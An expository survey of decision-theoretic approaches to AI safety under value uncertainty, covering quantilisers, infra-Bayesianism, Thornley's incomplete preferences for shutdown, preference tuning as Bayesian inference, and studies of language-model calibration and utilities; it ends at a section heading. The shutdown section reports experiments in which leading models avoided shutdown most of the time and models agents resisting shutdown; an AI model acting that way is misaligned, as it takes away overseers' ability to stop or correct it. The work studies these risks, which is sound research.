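His illustration has three kinds of variable. Some are valuable, and total value rises linearly with them. Others are necessary, like the existence of conscious minds, and if one falls below zero, the valuable variables add nothing. Variables of the third kind, which might include suffering, do harm that grows exponentially as they become more negative. The AI knows the candidates for each kind, but not which of them matter.

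Suppose there are 1,000 candidates for the necessary kind and only one of them matters. In a Bayesian mixture, letting one candidate fall below zero loses a thousandth of the expected value of the valuable variables. A minimiser treats it as losing everything, and would do so even if only one candidate in a trillion trillion mattered.

Suppose one of the 1,000 variables is already below zero and the valuable variables add up to 1 million. Leaving aside the third kind, the mixture assigns this world a value of 999,000, because there is a 99.9% chance that the failed variable is irrelevant. The minimiser assigns it 0. If offered a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing the variable in exchange for cutting the valuable total to 1, the minimiser accepts, because a billionth of 1 is more than 0. It would accept however large the original total was.

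Armstrong's mixture fails if designers leave out an important variable or put one in the wrong category, though misjudging how many candidates matter does little harm. He says his general claim is not fully proven. He also acknowledges that a crude minimum might be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs.

A reader objected that the argument may not work when an opponent decides the unknown facts, for example when a vehicle must cross ground that an enemy has mined, with some of the mines duds. Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which always explodes on the first road but only half the time on the second. A driver who takes the first road a third of the time faces a risk of 1/3 wherever the enemy puts the mine, and no other plan guarantees a lower risk. To find this plan, the driver has to look for the worst placement, as a minimiser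 would.

A Bayesian driver could expect the enemy to reason the same way and put the mine on the first road a third of the time. But then both roads carry a risk of 1/3, so expected utility gives her no reason to vary her route. If she always takes the same road, an enemy who watches her will mine it. This is a real but narrow gap in the argument, because most of an AI's uncertainty about human values doesn't come from an enemy.

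### Reasons that a limited agent can't state as a prior

Armstrong's argument also assumes that designers can express their reasons as utilities and credences. This is hard when their reason is that they have probably overlooked something. They could reserve 5% of their credence for "some other utility function", but the agent cannot calculate an average without knowing how that function rates each act. A worst-case rule has a similar problem, because the agent cannot take the minimum over functions that nobody has listed.

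The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether the Bayesian ideal is a useful guide for agents with limited time and memory. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he accepts Bayesian statistics but argues against the view that Bayesian reasoning defines perfect rationality and should therefore shape how we think about less capable minds.

Ngo compares the ideal reasoner to Blockhead, an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of an enormous table of responses. If the table listed the best action for anything the machine could observe in its first million years, the machine would behave like a perfect superintelligence for that long. But nobody would study it to learn how intelligence works, because it does nothing like thinking. Ngo makes a similar point about Solomonoff induction, which simulates every possible universe. That is a different activity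 from reasoning with limited resources, even if the two would agree in the infinite limit.

Ngo adds a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so she asks whether she should spend time considering evil demons. It has exact credences, so she asks whether to calculate hers to more decimal places. It gains nothing from making predictions before the evidence arrives, so she asks whether to stop making them. Each time, her friend Bob, a Bayesian, tells her to use common sense. Ngo concludes that the useful advice, such as starting from base rates, should be justified on its own merits.

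A related result in economics, the theory of the second best, is that if one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse. An agent with an incomplete list of hypotheses might therefore do better with a rule that an ideal agent would reject.

One commenter on Ngo's essay compared Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Nobody can build one, but a good engine designer knows about it. Another commenter had worked on a company's spelling checker and recognised that a decayed piece of its code was combining a prior with evidence. Two exponents in the formula differed for no good reason, which led the commenter to a flaw in how the company tested the program. These replies suggest that the ideal can help people find mistakes, but they don't show that a limited agent can use it to decide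 how cautious to be.

Roger Dearnaley tries to combine the two approaches in *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning*. He says a real agent falls short of the ideal in three ways: it lacks some hypotheses, its priors are inaccurate, and it can only approximate its updates. He recommends that the agent store an estimate of its own error alongside each credence.

These errors matter most when the agent compares many options. If it rates 40 options and its errors are independent and normally distributed, about two ratings will be wrong by two standard deviations or more, and one of these will probably be too high. Choosing the option with the highest rating then leads to regressional failure. Dearnaley suggests subtracting two standard deviations from each rating before comparing them. For example, if one option is rated 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and another is rated 12 with a standard deviation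 of 3, their adjusted ratings are 8 and 6, so the agent chooses the first.

With 200,000 options, the agent should subtract about 4.4 standard deviations. (The essay says five, but its 99.999% confidence level corresponds to about 4.4.) This figure grows so slowly with the number of options that a rough count of the serious ones is enough. If the agent is deciding whether to accept a single bet, Dearnaley sees no need to adjust.

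Unlike Armstrong's minimiser, this agent can still make trade-offs, since a large enough advantage will outweigh a large error. That partly supports Armstrong, because the agent's pessimism now rests on a calculation with probabilities. But those probabilities describe mistakes in the agent's reasoning rather than ways the world might be, so they don't fit easily into an ordinary prior. The adjustment also can't detect a mistake that raises every rating equally, or one the agent has no hypothesis about. For unfamiliar situations, Dearnaley recommends searching for new hypotheses and running small trials.

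### Sets of probabilities

Suppose someone with imprecise credences would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but would sell the ticket only for more than 50 cents. She behaves as if her probability for rain were every number from 0.3 to 0.5 and she judged each trade by the number that is worst for her, which is 0.3 when she buys and 0.5 when she sells.

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which is consistent with the worst-case rule.

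But the rule can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose the agent will choose a ticket on red or a ticket on black, and will win the same prize if the ball is yellow, whichever ticket it chooses. With the black ticket, it wins unless the ball is red, so its chance is exactly 2/3. With the red ticket, its chance could be as low as 1/3. It therefore plans to take the black ticket.

Before the agent chooses, someone draws a ball and truthfully says that it isn't yellow. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to every probability in its set, red now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3. Red has a better worst case than black, so the agent switches to the red ticket. It could have foreseen this when it made its plan.

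Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, repairs the rule. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it records, for each probability in the set, how likely this news was and what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. It then still compares 2/3 with 1/3 and keeps to its plan. If a yellow ball would have won nothing, the agent compares 0 for black with 1/3 for red and takes the red ticket.

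The repair makes belief revision depend on values. An agent using Bayes' rule can revise its probabilities without consulting its utilities, but when an infra-Bayesian agent hears news about the urn, how it must revise its set depends on what a yellow ball would have been worth to it.

The theory's main attraction is that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The learner that thought a fair coin must land heads either one third or two thirds of the time could instead have considered the true hypothesis "somewhere between one third and two thirds". Another hypothesis might be that every second toss lands heads, with the others left unspecified. A learner could use this pattern without modelling the remaining tosses. Realisability is then much easier to satisfy, because it requires only that one of the learner's partial descriptions be true.

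The agent can rely only on what the partial description guarantees. If the set is so wide that every act might end in disaster, all acts have the same worst case and the rule gives no guidance. The theory's basic results also take the utility function as given, so they help an agent with incomplete knowledge of the world more than one with incomplete knowledge of what people want.

### Quantilisers

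Jessica Taylor devised the quantiliser at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which announced it in *New paper* (2015) with the example of a trading program. A program that maximises its winnings on the stock market will do so even if that causes a crash. Designers may be unable to list everything the program should avoid, but they may know that ordinary traders rarely cause crashes.

A quantiliser starts with a baseline, B, which gives each act's probability under ordinary behaviour. It ranks the acts by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked fraction q of the baseline probability, and picks an act at random in proportion to the probability kept. The chance of picking any given act is therefore at most B(act)/q, and equals B(act)/q if the act was kept in full.

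Suppose ordinary behaviour causes disaster with a probability of one in a million, and the quantiliser samples from the best 1%. The probability of disaster is then at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous act ranks in the best 1%. If a disastrous act ranks first, a maximiser will take it for certain. The designers don't need to know which acts are disastrous or why the utility function overrates them.

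Average quality depends heavily on the choice of q. The language model with three possible answers ordinarily gives the bad third one, which the proxy ranks highest, only 2% of the time. If the model samples from the best half by the proxy's ranking, it gives the third answer 4% of the time and the first answer 96% of the time, which raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.88. If it samples from the best 1%, it always gives the third answer, and quality falls to 0.4.

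Small risks also add up. An agent that makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with about 1% for ordinary behaviour over the same number of choices. Designers could instead apply the rule once to a complete plan, but they would need to know how often people adopt each such plan.

The limit applies to good acts too. If ordinary researchers had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a particular cure, a quantiliser that samples from the best 1% of their actions would have at most a one-in-10-million chance. A quantiliser therefore suits tasks that people already do fairly well, but is little help with tasks that almost nobody can do.

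The guarantee depends entirely on a safe baseline, and the obvious source is a record of what people do. Designers could collect demonstrations of a task, rank them by a proxy, and train a system to imitate the best ones. But there are too few demonstrations to measure a one-in-a-million risk, so designers also need a model of human behaviour that is accurate about very rare acts. If the model gives disastrous acts a probability of one in 10,000 instead of the true one in a million, the limit on the probability of disaster rises to one in 100.

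Human behaviour may also be safe partly because people are slow and limited. A trade that is harmless when one person makes it could cause a market crash if thousands of copies of a program make it at once. There is also no record of how people behave with abilities they have never had. Choosing commands at random would avoid the need for records, but nearly all random commands achieve nothing, and there is no reason to think disasters are rare among the rest.

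A quantiliser therefore depends less on the accuracy of its utility function and more on the accuracy of its probabilities. Designers can tolerate serious mistakes in the scores if they have a good estimate of what people would ordinarily do. This trade-off is useful where such estimates are available, because observers can check them against behaviour, which they can't do with a utility function.

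### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Someone might have no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a free breakfast to the week by the sea would make her choose it. If it doesn't, her preferences are incomplete. She prefers the sea with breakfast to the sea without it, but ranks neither against the mountains. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the mountains the same number as both seaside weeks, while giving the week with breakfast a higher number than the week without.

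The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to make AI systems accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem of Thornley's that motivates the idea. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects if it stays on will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and an agent that prefers its prospects if it is off will press the button itself. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always have one of these two preferences, since exact ties are rare.

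Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends when the agent receives a shutdown signal. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so the agent reliably picks the better of two lives of equal length and picks at random between lives of different lengths. Given some further assumptions about competent choice, he proves that such an agent will not give up anything to change how likely it is to be shut down at one time rather than another.

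Consider an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist an early shutdown:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown uses up the materials for one paperclip but makes a later shutdown much more likely, so an expected-utility maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares the two acts separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown, even though its designers have failed to give it good values.

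The gaps in the agent's preferences matter mainly in training. A capable deployed agent will give at least a small probability to every length of life whatever it does, and Thornley shows that its preferences over such options can be complete. It then acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down. It still uses probabilities for everything else, including how many paperclips each act will produce.

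That certainty would often be false, and it makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it will earn a further $100 if people don't shut it down first. Working carries a 1% risk of early shutdown and stealing a 99% risk, so working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is reasonable as long as the first theft does little harm.

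Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax". He discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grids where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and to choose the lengths about equally often. But a longer game often has more coins. If the short game had 1 coin and the long game 100, an agent that chose each half the time would average 50.5, while an ordinary agent would learn to press the button and collect 100. In a deployed system, the loss of performance would be more likely to come from recklessness than from random choices.

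Whether the tax is justified depends on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence is weak. He cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen leading models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to comply, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72%. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. These results come from one harmless task, so they give little idea of what a much more capable system would do when more was at stake.

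*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with value uncertainty. It models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game by attaching to every act an instruction to shut down or continue. It also requires that preferences between acts not depend on preferences between instructions. Thornley separates the quality of a life from its length for a similar purpose.

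### Whether agents with other rules can be exploited

A traditional argument for expected utility is that anyone who departs from it can be drawn into trades that are sure to lose money. An agent that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots will pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the apple it started with, three pennies poorer. Proponents add that if advanced AI will avoid such losses, it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser and may abandon any other rule its designers choose.

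Incomplete preferences can cause the same trouble. Suppose the undecided traveller has a week by the sea with breakfast. She might exchange it for a week in the mountains, since she has no preference between them, and then exchange that for a week by the sea without breakfast, which is worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by making a plan at the start and keeping to it, or by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect present choices in this way. Thornley replies that designers only need an agent that can keep to a plan.

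Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, argues that the general argument fails at three points. The argument first needs a proof that breaking any axiom of expected utility leads to a certain loss. No such proof exists for continuity, the axiom that any bad outcome becomes worth risking for a better one if its probability is low enough. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to remove any risk of a terrible outcome, however tiny. This may be unwise, but it is not a certain loss, because without the payment the outcome might have happened.

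The argument also assumes that advanced AI will become immune to such trades. Bales doubts that immunity is worth the effort. A weakness does harm only if somebody knows about it and can exploit it, and anyone who wants to take advantage of an AI could also lie to it or threaten it. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those of the fruit trader, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. Satisfying every axiom also takes a lot of computation, which an AI might put to better use, for example by learning about finance. Bales accepts that competition may push AI systems some way towards expected utility, especially where people are likely to exploit them.

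Finally, Bales objects that we would learn very little from the conclusion, because any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. The fruit trader might value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two, in which case each exchange was a good one. To predict what an AI will do, we need to know something about which utility functions it could have.

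## Language models trained to predict and then trained on preferences

Language models are a useful test of whether beliefs and values can be separated, because companies train them on one and then the other. A model first learns to predict text, which gives it probabilities. The company then trains it on people's preferences, which changes those probabilities.

### From prediction to preference

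In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. (Strictly, it predicts the next token, which may be only part of a word.) The training penalises it by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose 30% of the texts containing a certain question continue with "yes" and 70% with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is

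−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 0.3. Like the Brier score, this penalty is strictly proper, so accurate probabilities do best. But these are probabilities about text. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, an accurate predictor will repeat it as often as they do.

In the second stage, the company trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. The usual formula is

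P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If 73% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns to score it about 1 higher than B. If 99% prefer A, the difference is about 4.6. The scores therefore measure how widely people agree, and a trivial improvement that nearly every rater notices can earn more than an important one that divides them. Raters often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two studies in which pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time.

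The company then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward. With no other constraint, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse", and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Companies therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let π₀(x) be the original probability of answer x, π(x) its new probability and r(x) its reward. The training tries to maximise

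Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / π₀(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the drift, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, define a new set of probabilities

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(x) = β log[π*(x) / π₀(x)] + β log Z. If we put this expression for r(x) into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

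β log Z − β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / π*(x)]

The remaining sum is the drift of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Each answer's tuned probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β).

Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.7, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. "Yes" gets a weight of 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and "no" keeps its weight of 0.7, so the tuned model answers "yes" with probability 2.22 / 2.92 ≈ 0.76. This scores about 0.54 on the training objective. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.30, and always answering "yes" would score 0.40.

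### What the tuned numbers mean

The original probability of 0.3 was a forecast of how a text would continue. The tuned probability of 0.76 combines that forecast with the raters' preference for "yes" and the engineers' choice of β. With no new evidence about the question, the model would have answered "yes" 41% of the time if the engineers had set β at 2, and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1.

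The problem remains even if raters reward only accuracy. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 30% of questions of some type, the model can't tell which, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. "Yes" then gets 0.3 on average and "no" gets 0.7. With β at 0.5, the tuned model answers "no" about 84% of the time, although "no" is right only 70% of the time. If we interpreted the frequency of its answers as its confidence, it would look overconfident.

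We can recover the reward by comparing the two models. For "yes", β log[π*(x) / π₀(x)] is 0.5 × log(0.76 / 0.3) ≈ 0.46, and for "no" it is 0.5 × log(0.24 / 0.7) ≈ −0.54. The difference is 1, as it should be. Without the original model, we could infer very little from the tuned probability of 0.76. It would also fit an original probability of 0.5 with a reward that favours "yes" by 0.58, or one of 0.9 with a reward that favours "no" by 0.52. This is much the same ambiguity as in the rescaling result, where behaviour depends only on the product of belief and value. Here the engineers can resolve it because they know β and kept a copy of the model from before the two were multiplied.

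Even with both models, we don't know the term β log Z, which is the same for every answer to a prompt but can differ between prompts. Rewards of 101 and 100 for two answers would have produced the same tuned model as rewards of 1 and 0, so we cannot tell whether a poor answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt also predict the same human comparisons, so the raters' choices never contained this information. The paper uses the formula to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method, DPO, is now common.

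### Tuning as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and e^(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. In the example, tuning multiplies the odds of "yes" by e² ≈ 7.4, the same effect as evidence 7.4 times as likely under "yes" as under "no". Korbak and colleagues argue that preference tuning is better understood as Bayesian inference than as reward maximisation. The Bayesian view explains the drift penalty, which otherwise looks arbitrary, because without the penalty there would be no prior.

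It also divides the work into two steps, in which engineers first define the distribution of answers they want and then find a way to sample from it. For example, they might want the original model's behaviour without the swearing. They could train a new model to approximate this, or run the old one and discard any answer that contains a swear word. If the result is bad, they can ask whether they defined the wrong target or approximated the right one poorly.

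The comparison with Bayes' rule is mathematically exact, but the hypothesis is unusual. Unlike ordinary evidence about rain, which changes the probability of rain, the reward changes the probability that "yes" is the answer to give, on the assumption that good answers earn high rewards. Engineers set the strength of this evidence, rather than observing it, when they choose β, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on such choices. They add that it does not explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the drift.

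Real training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that engineers often limit drift by stopping training early instead of relying on the penalty. It expresses doubt that the formal result holds in that case, but still describes the result as suggestive of what happens in practice.

The prior also gives little protection against a badly mistaken reward. Suppose the original model would give a bizarre answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above every other answer. With β at 0.5, tuning multiplies the answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the tuned model gives it 99.8% of the time. A quantiliser also starts from ordinary behaviour, but one that sampled from the best 1% of answers could multiply the bizarre answer's probability by at most 100, whereas exponential weighting has no such limit.

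### Calibration before and after tuning

If preference tuning changes probabilities in this way, it should damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 became the standard example. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that tuning on instructions and human feedback hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test of calibration, with more than 650 evaluations of models from four families. They asked each model mathematical and factual questions, sampled 50 answers to each question, and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the original models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including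 those with under a billion parameters. Many of the tuned versions were not, usually because they were overconfident.

Their explanation is that if a model's answers were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, it could lower its training penalty by making those answers slightly less likely. Because this improvement is easy, training should produce it, as long as the model can tell in advance how confident it will be. Training on a reward doesn't have this effect.

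A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B supports this. The original and a version trained to imitate example answers, still with the logarithmic penalty, were both better calibrated than a version that then went through DPO. This suggests that the preference stage caused the poorer calibration, at least in that model. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis found instruction tuning and synthetic training data to be the main causes.

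Step-by-step reasoning can also disturb calibration. When Nakkiran and colleagues let the original models reason this way about mathematics, the models became underconfident. Their most common answer to a school-level problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. A model can't estimate how confident it will be before it has done the reasoning, so the explanation predicts that calibration may fail here too.

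### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied models that learn by trial and error on questions with known answers. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence, q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward becomes

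p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by stating q = p and choosing the answer with the highest p. It gains nothing by giving answers that it can be sure are bad.

The logarithmic penalty is also strictly proper, but here it would teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

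Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, and removed some of the passages needed to answer them. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other sets of questions |
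|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training on mathematics instead gave an error on mathematical problems of 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the added term. The method almost removed miscalibration on the training task with little loss of accuracy, but an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

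The original model's error of 0.53 is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that original models are well calibrated. They measured how often a model repeats an answer, while Damani and colleagues measured the confidence it outputs when asked. A model's answers can vary appropriately even if it outputs "95%" after every one.

Later work changes when and how models learn to state confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies a Brier reward to the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models tend to start by stating confidences in a narrow range, so they rarely try other values and cannot learn that these would get more reward. Models that were first taught to use a wider range became better calibrated across 16 benchmarks.

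Another approach uses the original model to correct the tuned one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that this cut the calibration error of a Llama model trained with DPO from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions. Using a small untuned model from another company cut the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%. Such corrections may have a limit. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that further tuning for performance can take a model into a range where good calibration requires giving up some performance. The paper then adds a penalty to keep calibration error low.

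The scoring-rule rewards all need a correct answer to compare with the model's confidence. They can make a model's forecasts calibrated after tuning, but they are no test of whether the raters preferred the right things.

### Whether a model's choices fit a utility function

A reward model scores a language model's answers, but the language model may not have the same preferences about the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models to choose between pairs, showing each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²:

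P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the fitted numbers predict choices that were not used to fit them, the model's preferences are at least roughly consistent.

Consistency increased with the size and ability of the models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. As models grew larger and more able, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of its prizes. The same trend held when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a party winning an election was close to the average over its possible candidates. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60%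 of the time.

In their most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each country to the utility of saving N lives there. A model asked directly may deny any such preference.

This figure is fragile. If two countries share the same a, their values of b need to differ by only 2.3a to produce a tenfold exchange rate. When a is small, a slight difference in choices therefore implies a very large difference in the value of lives. The questions also presented each outcome as an observation and asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred. This comes close to measuring Jeffrey's news value, which depends on beliefs. For example, news that doctors saved 1,000 lives somewhere may suggest that a disaster happened there.

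Several later papers question whether the fitted numbers describe anything stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment setting, so it fits separate utilities for each setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models are fairly coherent about the economic content of a choice, but that irrelevant features of the prompt can change their answers.

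*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also points out that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice follows exactly the formula of a standard economic model of noisy choice. The scores that the network converts into probabilities can then serve as the options' utilities. But if tuning reached its optimum, the difference between two such scores is the difference in reward divided by β, *plus* the logarithm of the original odds. A utility measured this way therefore partly reflects how common an answer was in the training text. In the yes/no example, the reward contributes 2 in favour of "yes" and the original odds contribute −0.85, for a total of 1.15.

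Some odd choices could reflect either beliefs or values. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), most of the six models tended to reject or undervalue money offered for no inconvenience. When the researchers asked why, models often answered that the offer was suspicious. If we take those answers at face value, the models valued the money but doubted the offer. Choices about gambles are ambiguous too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) notes that someone who takes a small sure sum over a long shot may dislike risk or may value each extra dollar less than the last, and it does not try to separate the two.

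A utility function should also predict effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave a model the same open-ended task twice. Success led to an outcome the model had ranked high in one case and to one it had ranked low in the other, and judges rated the work without knowing which was which. The preferences did not reliably act as incentives. This suggests that a ranking obtained by asking "A or B?" may have little influence on what a model does in the middle of a task, although earlier work found that models' advice about donations and their refusals did follow such rankings.

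### Whether choices follow stated probabilities

Researchers can test a model's beliefs without knowing its utilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about whether the patient is ill, the diagnosis should add no information. Among patients given a 30% probability, those the model diagnosed as ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the others. The model should also become steadily more likely to diagnose illness as the stated probability rises. The paper proves that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities.

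The proof requires that the agent's utility depend only on the act and on whether the patient is ill. If it could also depend on the patient's other details, any behaviour would fit, as it does when utilities can vary freely with the state. A model that misreports its beliefs on purpose could still pass.

The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model setting and task failed the first test, though often narrowly. Knowing the diagnosis as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. In 9 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Only one combination clearly violated this condition.

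The failures may occur partly because a model reasons afresh in each conversation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half the variation in the models' answers came from the line of reasoning they had followed. A diagnosis from a second conversation could therefore contain information that the model missed in the first.

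Smolin and Wilder's main experiment gives the strongest evidence that capable models act on something like a single credence. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some requiring decisions. They estimated one hidden number per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

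They also presented the same decision in three forms. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that paid 2 to 1. An agent that maximises expected value would act at the same probability in all three. Weaker models did not, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet. These differences were largely absent in the strongest model.

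In these three forms, the prompt supplies the utilities, so the results show how well a model applies given values to its own beliefs. They don't establish Mazeika and colleagues' claim that a model has stable values of its own.

Small models still have trouble with the simpler task of estimating a probability and acting on it given stated costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. Across 20 datasets, models with up to 12 billion parameters often changed their stated probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs, and then acted against the probabilities they had stated.

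The researchers trained each model to keep the probability it had given before seeing any costs and to choose the act with the best expected result. This made the models substantially more coherent, including on subjects and wordings not in the training. In some prompts, the researchers also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. Models trained on these prompts learned to report a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide.

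## Building prediction and choice as separate parts

Preference tuning mixes a language model's predictions with people's preferences, but engineers could keep the two separate. One part of a system would estimate what is likely, and people or a separate program would decide what to do. In the 1950s, philosophers argued about whether scientists could divide work in the same way, by sticking to the facts and leaving values to others.

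### Scientists and the cost of error

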